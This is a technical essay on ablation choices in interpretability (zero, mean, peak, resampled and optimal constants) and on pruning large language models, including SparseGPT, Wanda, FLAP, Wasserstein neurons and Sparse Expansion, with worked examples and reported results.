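*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. For attention neurons, the effect of zero ablation also depends on how a constant is split between the value biases and the output bias, which is arbitrary. Mean and peak ablation give the same result for any split, because the mean and the peak shift by the same amount as the neuron's activations.

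### The argument for the peak

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation for attention pre-out neurons. They suppose that each neuron has a default value, typically zero, when the input contains nothing relevant, and moves away from it in proportion to the features it responds to. Replacing the activation with any constant removes the same information, but the further the constant is from the default, the more harm it does by putting the model in unfamiliar states. If the peak of the neuron's activation histogram marks the default, the peak should be the best constant.

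However, a peak in a neuron's activations doesn't prove that the neuron has a default value. A neuron with Gaussian activations around zero also has a peak there, but it may carry information on every token. If a neuron has two peaks, the taller one may only reflect which kind of text is more common in the dataset. A default value is more plausible for neurons in a head that attends to the first token whenever no other token is relevant, because their activations are then nearly constant.

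The split between lost information and unfamiliar states omits a third kind of harm, in which the replacement makes the model treat the input as a different, familiar one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and all other harm from the replacement "spoofing", which includes both this case and unfamiliar states. A common value can therefore be as misleading as a rare one. For example, if a neuron is usually at 0 on prose and at 4 on code, setting it to 0 on code could make later layers treat the code as prose.

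Some evidence suggests that harm grows with distance. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues on activation patching, which replaces activations with values from another run of the model. They found that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the replacement. But this distance is measured from the neuron's actual value on the current input, not from its default. On a token where the neuron would have been at 4, a replacement of 1.2 is closer to that value than the default of 0 is.

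Setting every neuron to its own peak may produce a combination that never normally occurs. Suppose three neurons in a head always have the values (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), each on a third of tokens. Each neuron's peak is at 1, but (1, 1, 1) never occurs. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining a neuron's value, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that the model has never received. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, but these can be harmless or misleading depending on how the rest of the network responds to them.

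### A neuron that is usually at 0 and sometimes at 4

Suppose that a neuron's activation is 0 on 70% of tokens and 4 on the other 30%. Its peak is 0 and its mean is 1.2, a value it never takes. The mean nevertheless has the smaller squared error:

$$0.7\times1.2^2+0.3\times2.8^2=3.36,\qquad 0.3\times4^2=4.8.$$

The peak has the smaller absolute error, at $0.3\times4=1.2$, compared with $0.7\times1.2+0.3\times2.8=1.68$ for the mean.

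The peak gives a low absolute error here only because it is also the median, which always minimises that error. If the neuron were at 0 on 40% of tokens and spread evenly between 3 and 5 on the rest, the peak would still be 0, but its absolute error would be 2.4, compared with 1.9 for the mean and 1.8 for the median. The peak roughly minimises the share of tokens on which the replacement differs noticeably from the true value.

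The damage to the model depends on how the replacement value affects later layers, which none of these errors directly measures. Suppose the model is choosing between two possible next tokens, and the log-odds of the second token are $2(x-2)$, where $x$ is the activation of the neuron whose activation is either 0 or 4. The model then gives the second token a probability of 2% when the neuron is at 0 and 98% when it is at 4. The last column of the table shows the average KL divergence between the original predictions and those after ablation.

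| Replacement | Squared error | Absolute error | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or peak (0) | 4.80 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Mean (1.2) | 3.36 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| Optimal constant (1.59) | 3.51 | 1.84 | 0.53 |
| Resampling (0 or 4) | 6.72 | 1.68 | 1.62 |

The best constant makes the model give the second token a probability of 31%, its average before ablation. Using the peak value does worse because it makes the model confidently wrong on 30% of tokens. Resampling makes the model confidently wrong on 42%, even though it only inserts values that the neuron actually takes.

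The order reverses if later layers use only $|x-2|$. They then receive 2 whether the neuron is at 0 or 4, so the neuron gives them no information. Replacing it with its peak or a resampled value has no effect. Replacing it with the mean changes $|x-2|$ to 0.8 on every token, which could do a lot of damage.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the model's output depends linearly on the activation, the slopes are statistically independent of the activation, and damage is measured as the squared distance between the old and new outputs. They argue that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice in real models, which are highly nonlinear. The peak of the activation distribution can also be an arbitrarily poor choice.

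### Removing random attention neurons

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the replacements in Mistral 7B, OPT-1.3B, RoBERTa Large and a vision transformer. They removed random attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, and repeated this with three random seeds. The table shows percent accuracy with half the neurons removed. The language models predicted tokens from the Pile, and the vision transformer classified ImageNet pictures.

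| | Mistral 7B | OPT-1.3B | RoBERTa Large | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.1 | 55.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 41.8 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling | 18 to 27 | 26 to 30 | 16 to 25 | 39 |

In all three language models, the peak did best, followed by the mean and then zero, but the differences were modest. Mistral lost 12.0 percentage points with zero ablation and 8.8 with peak ablation, so using the peak avoided about a quarter of the loss. Pochinkov and colleagues expected the methods to perform similarly because most of these neurons are symmetric around zero, which puts both the peak and the mean close to zero.

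The peak outperformed the mean most clearly in Mistral, where the gap was 1.6 points and results varied by 0.7 points or less between seeds. In OPT and RoBERTa, the gap was about as large as the variation between seeds for mean ablation. In the vision transformer, results for the different constants were about 1 point apart but varied by 2.5 to 5.4 points between seeds, so no constant was clearly better.

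In OPT, accuracy varied between seeds by 0.2 points when removed neurons were set to their peak, but by 2.8 points when they were set to zero. A few neurons centred far from zero could explain this, since zero ablation would do much more harm whenever the random selection included them. Removing only neurons whose mean and peak are far from each other and from zero would test the default-value account more directly. If the account is right, the peak's advantage should be much larger for those neurons.

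With 90% of the neurons removed, the peak still did slightly better than zero or the mean in Mistral and OPT. In RoBERTa the order reversed, with accuracies of 11.2% for zero, 10.5% for the mean and 6.4% for the peak. This reversal is weak evidence about the best replacement, because RoBERTa's loss was between 13.0 and 13.5 with all three constants, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. The vision transformer's accuracy was at most 0.5%.

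Resampling did much worse than the constants at 50%, but the test was harsh because most of the inputs used to produce replacement activations look nothing like the test data. Pochinkov and colleagues used random characters, random tokens or OPT-generated text, and random pixels for the vision transformer. Activations from other Pile texts might do less damage, but resampling would probably still have some disadvantage. If a neuron has standard deviation $s$, replacing its activation with an independent value from the same distribution gives an average squared error of $2s^2$, twice that of using the mean.

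In earlier work on selective pruning, Pochinkov and Schoots tried adding the removed neurons' mean effect to the output bias, using averages from the retain dataset. They reported that this did not work well for attention neurons in early tests. The two findings may be compatible, because selective pruning aims to reduce coding ability much more than general ability, and a correction that preserves both wouldn't necessarily increase that difference.

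### Training the replacement

Li and Janson's optimal ablation chooses the constant directly by its effect on the model:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on input $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction when $a$ replaces the component's activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The component may be a neuron, a whole attention head or a feed-forward block.

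No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the optimal constant. This is true by definition for other constants, including zero, the mean and the peak. A resampled value is a constant drawn at random, so its average damage is an average over constants. That average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing. The optimal constant may still mislead the model somewhat, since there may be no value that the model treats as missing information.

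There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to fill in the recipient's name. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. If these figures are typical, most of the damage that the usual methods measure on such tasks comes from the replacement value rather than from lost information.

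The constants also changed which components seemed important. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

A trained constant can carry information about the dataset, though not about the particular input. If every test sentence ends with a name, the constant can push the model towards names in general, as can a mean over those sentences. The post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* uses this task to argue that the choice of ablation determines which question an experiment answers. To find every component that helps produce the right name, including those that establish that a name comes next, one should use zero ablation. A mean over ordinary web text would serve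 the same purpose. To find the components that choose between the names, one should use the mean over similar sentences.

In models trained with dropout, zero might come to signal that a neuron is missing, which would make zero ablation more accurate. Li and Janson warn that dropout also makes models more likely to spread the same computation over many components, so removing any one of them may be less informative. Standard dropout doesn't switch off individual attention pre-out neurons, so it gives little reason to expect zero to be neutral for them.

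Li and Janson didn't test peak ablation. One could train constants to replace the off-centre and two-peaked attention neurons in OPT and see whether the constants end up near the peak, near the mean or somewhere else. For neurons with two peaks, one could also use an extension that Li and Janson propose, which trains several constants and uses whichever suits each input best. If two constants are enough to restore the model's predictions, the neuron's exact value within each peak doesn't matter. But this test gives only a lower bound on the damage, because it picks the better constant after seeing the result.

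### Compensating for pruned neurons

A pruned model can store the constant that replaces a removed neuron in the layer's output bias. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called FLAP, which does this with each removed neuron's mean activation. Because the layer's output is linear in its neurons' activations, this is the constant correction that minimises the squared error in that output, whatever the shape of the activation distributions.

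FLAP also accounts for this correction when choosing which neurons to remove. It scores each neuron by the variance of its activation times the squared length of its output weight vector, which is the mean squared change that remains after the correction. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every token scores zero, and FLAP can remove it with no effect. An and colleagues found many neurons in LLaMA models whose activations varied little between texts.

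The compensation helps only with neurons whose mean isn't zero. If a neuron's activations follow a double exponential distribution centred on zero, the added bias is zero and the result is the same as plain deletion. The compensation also makes little difference for a neuron that is usually inactive and occasionally very active, because its mean is small compared with its informative values.

FLAP outperformed two other methods when An and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-7B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.6 to 31.8 with FLAP. It reached 366 with Wanda-sp, an adaptation of an earlier method that doesn't use compensation, and 112 with LLM-Pruner, or 38 after additional training.

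These comparisons combine the effects of the compensation, the score and the way FLAP divides the pruning between layers. But An and colleagues also tested Wanda-sp's score with compensation while removing the same share of every layer. This gave a perplexity of 85 or 129, depending on how they divided the pruning between attention and feed-forward blocks. Both are far below 366, which suggests the compensation made a large difference. FLAP's way of dividing the pruning between layers lowered perplexity further to 34, and its variance-based score then lowered it to 31.8.

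With 20% of the model pruned, FLAP had a much better perplexity than Wanda-sp (14.6 compared with 22.1) but a slightly lower average on seven tests of common-sense reasoning (62.1% compared with 63.4%). The unpruned model averaged 63.3% on the same tests.

### The case for resampling

In circuit analysis, researchers try to find a small set of components that explains how a model performs a task. *Causal scrubbing*, a method that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published in 2022, tests such explanations by resampling. If an explanation implies that a component doesn't matter, replacing its activation with one from another random input shouldn't change the model's average performance.

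Chan and colleagues object to zero and mean ablation partly because both can insert values that the component never produces. They argue that such values can distort measured performance in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting an irrelevant component to its mean happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation will then appear to hurt performance on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and to improve it where they are too low.

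Replacing a component's output with a constant can also hide the component's importance. In another of their examples, a model normally relies on modules 1 and 2, but it learned during dropout training to use module 3 whenever module 2 is at zero, so zero ablation of module 2 has almost no effect. Resampling module 2 does cause harm, because the module still seems to be working but provides the wrong information.

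Whether that harm should count depends on the question. It refutes the claim that the model doesn't use module 2. But if the question is whether the model could work without module 2, zero ablation gives the right answer, and the harm from resampling only shows that wrong information is worse than none. Li and Janson are asking this second question when they treat resampling's extra damage as an error, and so is anyone who wants to prune the model.

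Resampling also preserves more of the relationships between neurons if all of a head's activations come from the same input. In the earlier example with three neurons, it would insert only combinations that occur. This advantage partly disappears when researchers replace a random half of the neurons, as Pochinkov and colleagues did, because each head then mixes activations from two inputs.

### How much the choice matters in practice

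Zero and mean ablation give similar results for some large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads that matter for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on word problems fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, while performance on general tasks fell by 1% with either. Removing five random heads lowered performance on the word problems by about 6%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small ranks highest for recalling facts under both methods.

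Zero ablation and mean ablation should agree most closely when neurons have means near zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports results consistent with this. The study ablated the units that responded most strongly to grammatical errors and compared the resulting drops in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five model families with mean activations very close to zero, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, where many means were not. However, the paper describes the replacement value as a mean over all units in all layers. If this was a single number for the whole model, positive and negative means would cancel and the replacement would be close to zero, even if individual units had means far from zero. The high correlations would then be weak evidence about mean ablation of individual neurons.

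In circuit analysis, the replacement value can change the size of the circuit found. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, so the extracted circuits had to include more components to perform well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models with mostly zero weights and replaced every neuron outside a circuit with its mean activation. However, when Drori replicated this work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss.

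A smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate, because the search may remove a set of neurons whose replacement values happen to push the model towards the right answer. The circuit then looks sufficient partly because of the values given to the neurons outside it. Testing the same circuit with different replacement values, without repeating the search, would help to reveal this.

Smaller claims seem more sensitive to the ablation method. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a 2026 post, found that changing the method changed which attention head appeared responsible for a sparse autoencoder feature, but it tested only one claim in one layer of one model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that the field has no principled way to tell when unfamiliar activations invalidate a result.

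One precaution that takes little compute is to measure how far apart zero, the mean and the peak are for each neuron, in standard deviations. If the gaps are small for all the ablated neurons, the choice among these constants probably matters little, though the optimal constant could still be a different value. If the gaps are large, repeating the experiment with each constant shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

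## Pruning the weights of strongly non-Gaussian neurons

Unstructured pruning removes only some of a neuron's input weights, whereas ablation replaces its whole activation. How well the pruned neuron can reproduce its original outputs may depend on how those outputs are distributed. Researchers studying this question mostly look at the weighted sum that a feed-forward neuron computes, before any nonlinear function is applied.

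### How one-shot pruning chooses weights

One-shot methods prune a trained model without retraining it. They run a small calibration set through the model, often 128 passages of text, and prune each layer so that its outputs change as little as possible. If a neuron has weights $w$ before pruning and $\hat w$ afterwards, and $x_t$ is the layer's input on token $t$, the total squared error is

$$\sum_t (w\cdot x_t-\hat w\cdot x_t)^2=(w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w),\qquad H=\sum_t x_t x_t^\top.$$

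Each entry of $H$ is the product of two inputs, summed over all tokens. The error depends on the text only through these sums, which are the inputs' second moments. Two calibration sets with the same $H$ therefore give the same pruned weights, even if the neuron's outputs are Gaussian on one set and two-peaked on the other. All neurons in a layer share the same $H$.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, remove a weight and adjust the remaining ones to compensate. With the best possible adjustment, removing weight $w_m$ adds

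$$\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

to the squared error. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a mean square of 1, and their product averages 0.9. Removing $w_1$ then adds only $0.19\,w_1^2$ to the mean squared error, because SparseGPT adds $0.9\,w_1$ to the other weight. Doing this exactly for every neuron would take too long, so SparseGPT goes through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights it hasn't reached yet. It can prune a 175-billion-parameter model in under 4.5 hours. In OPT-175B, it removed up to 60% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, whereas removing the smallest weights made the model collapse beyond 30%.

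*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler method, Wanda. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the root mean square of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT's formula gives the square of this score if one ignores the off-diagonal entries of $H$. With half the weights removed from LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tests was 54.2% for Wanda, 54.9% for SparseGPT and 46.9% for removing the smallest weights. The unpruned model scored 60.0%.

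The squared error of a layer's outputs is only a stand-in for damage to the model. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) calls methods that rely on this error "gradient-blind", because they don't account for how a change in the layer's output affects the model's loss. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that their scores can't be compared across layers, so these methods usually remove the same share of weights from every layer.

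### Equal squared errors can have different effects

Suppose one of a neuron's inputs is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and has a weight of 1. Another input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has a weight of 0.1. If all the inputs are independent and the others average zero, removing either weight gives a mean squared error of 0.01, so SparseGPT and Wanda would each give the two weights the same importance score.

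Removing the first weight changes the output by 1 on 1% of tokens, while removing the second changes it by 0.1 on every token. If the rest of the neuron's output is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first weight produces a small second peak, five standard deviations from the main one. Removing the first weight erases this peak, and removing the second only makes the main peak slightly narrower. Which change does more harm depends on how later layers use the output, and $H$ contains no information about that.

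### Wasserstein neurons and mapping difficulty

Sawmya and colleagues looked for neurons with unusual output distributions in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They treated each row of the feed-forward matrices as a neuron, recorded its outputs, and ranked the neurons by the Wasserstein distance of their output distributions from a Gaussian. Most looked fairly Gaussian, but every feed-forward block had a small group of neurons with very irregular distributions. They named these Wasserstein neurons. In Llama-2-7B, they occurred in all the gate and up matrices but only some of the down matrices. There is no fixed cutoff, but most of the experiments use the top 3% of neurons, and one uses the top 10%.

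These neurons develop early in training. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, all the neurons started out close to Gaussian. The neurons that ended up in the top 3% were clearly different after 5,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens), and their distances from a Gaussian then levelled off.

Sawmya and colleagues argue that Wasserstein neurons have the job of telling similar inputs apart. They measure this with mapping difficulty, which averages a ratio over pairs of tokens:

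$$\text{MD}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\ \frac{|y_i-y_j|/N_y}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert/N_x}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input on token $i$ and $y_i$ is the neuron's output. $N_x$ is the largest distance between any two inputs, and $N_y$ is the median distance between two of the neuron's outputs. A neuron has a high mapping difficulty if it often gives very different outputs for similar inputs. Dividing by the median removes the effect of the neuron's output scale. Mapping difficulty uses the median rather than the mean because a few widely separated pairs of outputs, which are the ones of interest, would inflate the mean.

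A neuron computes a weighted sum, so $y_i-y_j=w\cdot(x_i-x_j)$. To separate two similar inputs, its weight vector has to point largely along the direction in which they differ. *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* (first version, 2024) argues that mappings that separate similar inputs are the hardest to preserve with fewer weights. It shows a neuron in Pythia-1.4B that sometimes maps two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to outputs separated by most of the neuron's output range.

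Mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance are strongly correlated, and Kong and colleagues treat them as proxies for each other in their work on grammar. But part of this correlation may come from how mapping difficulty is defined. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would be proportional to the mean output difference divided by the median one, which depends only on the shape of the output distribution. That ratio is 1.18 for a Gaussian, 1.31 for a double exponential, and 2.2 for a neuron with 10% of its tokens in a Gaussian group ten within-group standard deviations from the rest. For two equal Gaussian groups four standard deviations apart, it is 1.13, lower than for a single Gaussian, so selecting neurons with high mapping difficulty favours lopsided distributions over balanced ones.

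Real inputs are not all equally far apart, so the measure also contains some information about how a neuron treats similar inputs. One could find out how much by randomly shuffling each neuron's outputs across tokens and recomputing mapping difficulty, which would preserve the output distribution but destroy any connection with the inputs. If the correlation with Wasserstein distance stayed almost as strong, the original correlation would be little evidence of how these neurons treat similar inputs.

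### Pruning 3% of the neurons

The main experiment tests whether Wasserstein neurons are unusually sensitive to pruning. Sawmya and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune the weights of the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in every feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B, and left all other neurons intact. They repeated this with the neurons with the highest output means, the highest output variances or the largest average weights, and with random neurons.

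Pruning the Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity the most, and the gap widened as more weights were removed. It also did much more damage than pruning random neurons on tests of reading comprehension, factual knowledge, mathematics and general reasoning. Most of the model's abilities survived the pruning of random neurons. Pruning Wasserstein neurons particularly harmed mathematics and general reasoning, and performance collapsed at 95% sparsity or above. At 95% sparsity, a gate neuron keeps only about 205 of its 4,096 weights. The first version of the paper reports the same pattern for perplexity in Llama 2 7B.

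The comparison with high-variance neurons helps to rule out massive activations as the reason that pruning strongly non-Gaussian neurons did more harm. The few neurons that produce massive activations could have large Wasserstein distances, and damaging them can ruin a model. But outliers also increase the variance, so these neurons would probably be in the high-variance group too, and pruning that group did less harm.

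The experiment doesn't separate two reasons why pruning a neuron might be harmful. Its output may be hard to reproduce with fewer weights, or the model may depend on it so much that even a small error matters. Only the first reason is specific to pruning. A follow-up could match each Wasserstein neuron with a more Gaussian one that does equal damage when fixed at its mean, then compare the effects of pruning each. It could also include neurons with high skewness or kurtosis, since the comparison groups covered only the size and spread of the outputs and the size of the weights.

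### What pruning does to the outputs

As SparseGPT removes more weights, the outputs of Wasserstein neurons become more Gaussian. Sawmya and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distances of the top 3% of neurons fell considerably at high sparsity, while those of random neurons hardly changed. The means and variances of the outputs also moved towards zero.

The shrinking follows from minimising squared error. When the remaining weights minimise this error, the mean square of the original outputs equals the mean square of the pruned outputs plus the mean squared error, so any error makes the pruned outputs smaller on average.

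The shift toward a more Gaussian shape is more surprising, because a pruned neuron sums fewer terms. A likely explanation is that the irregular shape came from many weights lining up with some feature of the text, and that pruning weakens this alignment. A neuron with 4,096 inputs still has about 410 left at 90% sparsity, which is enough for the central limit theorem to remain relevant.

For example, suppose a feature shifts every input to a neuron slightly in the direction that raises the output, each input also has independent Gaussian noise, and all the weights have the same size. Keeping a random share $k$ of the weights multiplies the gap between outputs with and without the feature by $k$ and the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt k$, so the gap measured in standard deviations is multiplied by $\sqrt k$. If the feature is present half the time and the two groups of outputs start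 six standard deviations apart, removing 90% of the weights would leave them 1.9 apart, and their two peaks would merge into one. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove more carefully and adjusts the ones it keeps, so a real neuron's peaks should survive more pruning than this.

SparseGPT also removes more weights from Wasserstein neurons than from others. In a layer of Pythia-1.4B pruned to 80% sparsity, the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance lost about 6% more weights than average. Sawmya and colleagues attribute this partly to these neurons having slightly smaller weights. Only one of these neurons was also in the top 3% by average weight size, compared with about seven expected by chance.

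Small weights lead to this result because of how SparseGPT scores weights. It chooses which weights to remove in blocks of 128 inputs, comparing them across all the neurons in the layer. The neurons share $H$, so the scores of two weights on the same input differ only because of the weights' sizes, and neurons with smaller weights lose more of them. Wanda avoids this by removing the same share of weights from every neuron.

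An obvious remedy is to leave Wasserstein neurons unpruned and remove more weights from the rest. Sawmya and colleagues tried this in Llama-2-7B, and it made perplexity worse at every level of sparsity:

| Wasserstein neurons left unpruned | 50% of weights removed | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 366 |
| Top 3% | 6.3 | 14.7 | 40.4 | 396 |
| Top 10% | 6.5 | 19.5 | 79.5 | 8,066 |

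Leaving some neurons unpruned means pruning the others considerably more. At 80% overall sparsity, leaving 3% of neurons unpruned means that the others keep 17.5% of their weights instead of 20%. The figure of 8,066 is not very informative, because leaving 10% of neurons unpruned at 90% sparsity removes every weight from the others. Sawmya and colleagues didn't try giving Wasserstein neurons just a few extra weights, or leaving the same number of random neurons unpruned. The experiment therefore shows that leaving Wasserstein neurons entirely unpruned takes too many weights from the other neurons, but not that giving them some extra weights would be a mistake.

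### Sparse Expansion

Sawmya and colleagues then tried pruning the same neuron differently for different inputs. Their method, Sparse Expansion, groups a layer's calibration inputs by similarity, usually into 16 clusters. It makes a copy of the layer's weights for each cluster and prunes that copy with SparseGPT, using only the second moments of that cluster's inputs. When the model runs, each token goes to the copy for the nearest cluster. Each pruned copy of a neuron therefore has to reproduce only part of the neuron's original distribution.

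To test how clustering affects distribution shape in one layer of Pythia-1.4B, they computed each neuron's Wasserstein distance within every cluster and averaged the results, weighted by cluster size. Among the 10% of neurons with the highest original distances, this average was lower than the original distance for 98%, and the median reduction was 42%. Across all neurons, it was lower for 68%, and the median reduction was 19%. Mapping difficulty fell by a median of only 9% in the top group and 2% overall.

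These reductions fit the idea that an irregular distribution is a mixture of simpler ones, but a typical neuron in the top group still kept more than half of its distance from a Gaussian. Selecting the neurons with the most extreme values also makes a reduction more likely, whatever the method, so clustering the inputs at random would provide a useful baseline.

Splitting the inputs made irregular neurons easier to prune. At 90% sparsity, Sparse Expansion reproduced the outputs of one Wasserstein neuron in Llama-2-7B 77% better than SparseGPT did, and those of a random neuron 18% better. Nearly all neurons improved. With half of the feed-forward weights removed, the model's perplexity rose from 5.12 to 5.58 with Sparse Expansion and to 5.71 with SparseGPT. The advantage was larger under heavier compression. When two of every four consecutive weights were kept and stored in three bits each,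 perplexity was 7.1 with Sparse Expansion and 13.1 with SparseGPT.

The drawback is that the model has to store all 16 copies of a layer, although each token uses only one. At 50% sparsity, the copies together contain eight times as many nonzero weights as the original layer, so the method matches SparseGPT in computation but needs far more memory. Using just two clusters brought little benefit. Sawmya and colleagues say the method probably isn't practical without further work on memory, and present it mainly as a way to study these neurons.

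### Preserving differences between outputs

*The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents pruning methods that are based on separating similar inputs and need no extra copies. It applies these methods to the gate and up matrices, where Wasserstein neurons are most common, and prunes the rest of the model with Wanda or SparseGPT.

Their simplest method, Wisp, pairs up random tokens and replaces the size of each input in Wanda's score with the size of its difference between the paired tokens. Whisper makes the corresponding change to SparseGPT, using second moments of the differences instead of the inputs. The average squared difference between two random values is twice their variance, so Wisp is equivalent to Wanda with the standard deviation of each input in place of its root mean square, as Kong and colleagues show. Computing Wisp this way gave almost identical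 results. Neither Wisp nor Whisper uses information about the shape of the distribution of a neuron's outputs.

A third method, Wisp+, does use each neuron's own outputs. For each neuron, it finds the 0.5% of token pairs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between their inputs. It then scores each weight by multiplying its size by the average difference in its input over those pairs, so the weights that help most to separate the pairs score highest. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text with 65% of the weights removed.

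| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Wanda | 18.8 | 5.9 | 36.5 | 5.6 |
| Wisp | 14.6 | 5.6 | 34.9 | 5.5 |
| Wisp+ | 13.2 | 5.4 | 30.1 | 5.5 |
| SparseGPT | 10.6 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Whisper | 9.5 | 4.8 | 13.1 | 4.7 |

In Llama 2 7B, about three quarters of the improvement from Wanda to Wisp+ comes from subtracting the mean, which Wisp already does. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about a quarter comes from this, so looking at each neuron's own outputs matters more there. The differences are small with half the weights removed. Whisper did best in all four models without using output shape, which suggests adjusting the remaining weights matters more than choosing which weights to keep by output shape.

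Removing a weight can also shift the neuron's average output, which Wisp doesn't account for because it subtracts the mean. Kong and colleagues found that relying too heavily on differences made neurons' average outputs drift and eventually raised perplexity, so Whisper mixes in a small amount of the ordinary second moments.

Wisp+ preserved the mapping difficulty of Wasserstein neurons best, while Wisp did about as well as Wanda on this measure, even though its perplexity was better. When Kong and colleagues used Wisp+ for only some neurons and Wisp for the rest, the gain was steepest for the neurons with the highest mapping difficulty, but most of the others also benefited. Pruning only the gate matrices of Llama 2 7B with Wisp+ gave a perplexity of 5.72, compared with 5.84 for Wanda. The two methods were practically equal when only the up matrices were pruned, which fits the theory less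 well because those matrices also contain many Wasserstein neurons.

### How pruned models fail

Most of these comparisons rely on perplexity, which can rank damaged models in the wrong order. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned whole neurons and attention heads from GPT-2 and tested it on name-completion sentences like those Li and Janson used. The unpruned model ranked the recipient's name above the giver's 94.8% of the time. Removing the 30% of feed-forward neurons with the smallest input weights reduced this to 17.7%, far below chance. Removing 30% of the heads at random reduced it only to 36.4%, yet that model's perplexity was 140, almost twice the 75 of the model with pruned neurons.

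After neuron pruning, the model still had all 26 heads known to matter for this task, but some now attended to the wrong name. One gave 65% of its attention to the giver and 5% to the recipient. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the heads relied on the largest neurons and that pruning removed these, but they describe their method as removing the smallest. Wasserstein neurons had slightly smaller weights than average in Pythia-1.4B, so pruning may have removed a disproportionate number of them. One could check this by computing the Wasserstein distances of the removed neurons.

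Models that reason at length before answering can fail by repeating themselves. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that the models it tested became more likely to loop as sparsity rose. At 70% sparsity, two models derived from Qwen were roughly three to six times as likely to loop as before pruning. Siam and colleagues, who remove whole neurons, found that a pruned model sometimes gives the correct answer and then fails to stop, which a test that checks only the answer would miss.

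Such failures can depend heavily on the calibration text. In *OBC-Prune* (2026), a pruned reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed on 52% of mathematics problems when calibrated on ordinary web text, but on only 16% with the paper's own calibration data. The unpruned model collapsed on 0.8%. Text that resembles the model's intended use gives more relevant second moments, so better calibration may prevent some failures even if the pruning method ignores the shape of the output distribution.

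Some evidence also suggests that pruning doesn't mainly destroy rare signals. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small models before and after pruning, and found that features active on many tokens were more likely to disappear than rare, specialised ones. This happened both with Wanda and when removing the smallest weights. However, the surviving features were no more important to the model's output than the lost ones, so counting surviving features is a poor measure of damage.

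## Negative activations and grammar in strongly non-Gaussian neurons

In models that use GELU or SiLU, much of the irregular structure in the distributions of Wasserstein neurons lies below zero, a range that many interpretability methods ignore.

### Why negative values seemed unimportant

Researchers commonly assume that a neuron represents whatever makes its activation strongly positive. They read the texts that produce its highest activations, or count how often it is positive in each language. This makes sense for a ReLU neuron, because later layers receive zero from it whether its pre-activation is −1 or −5.

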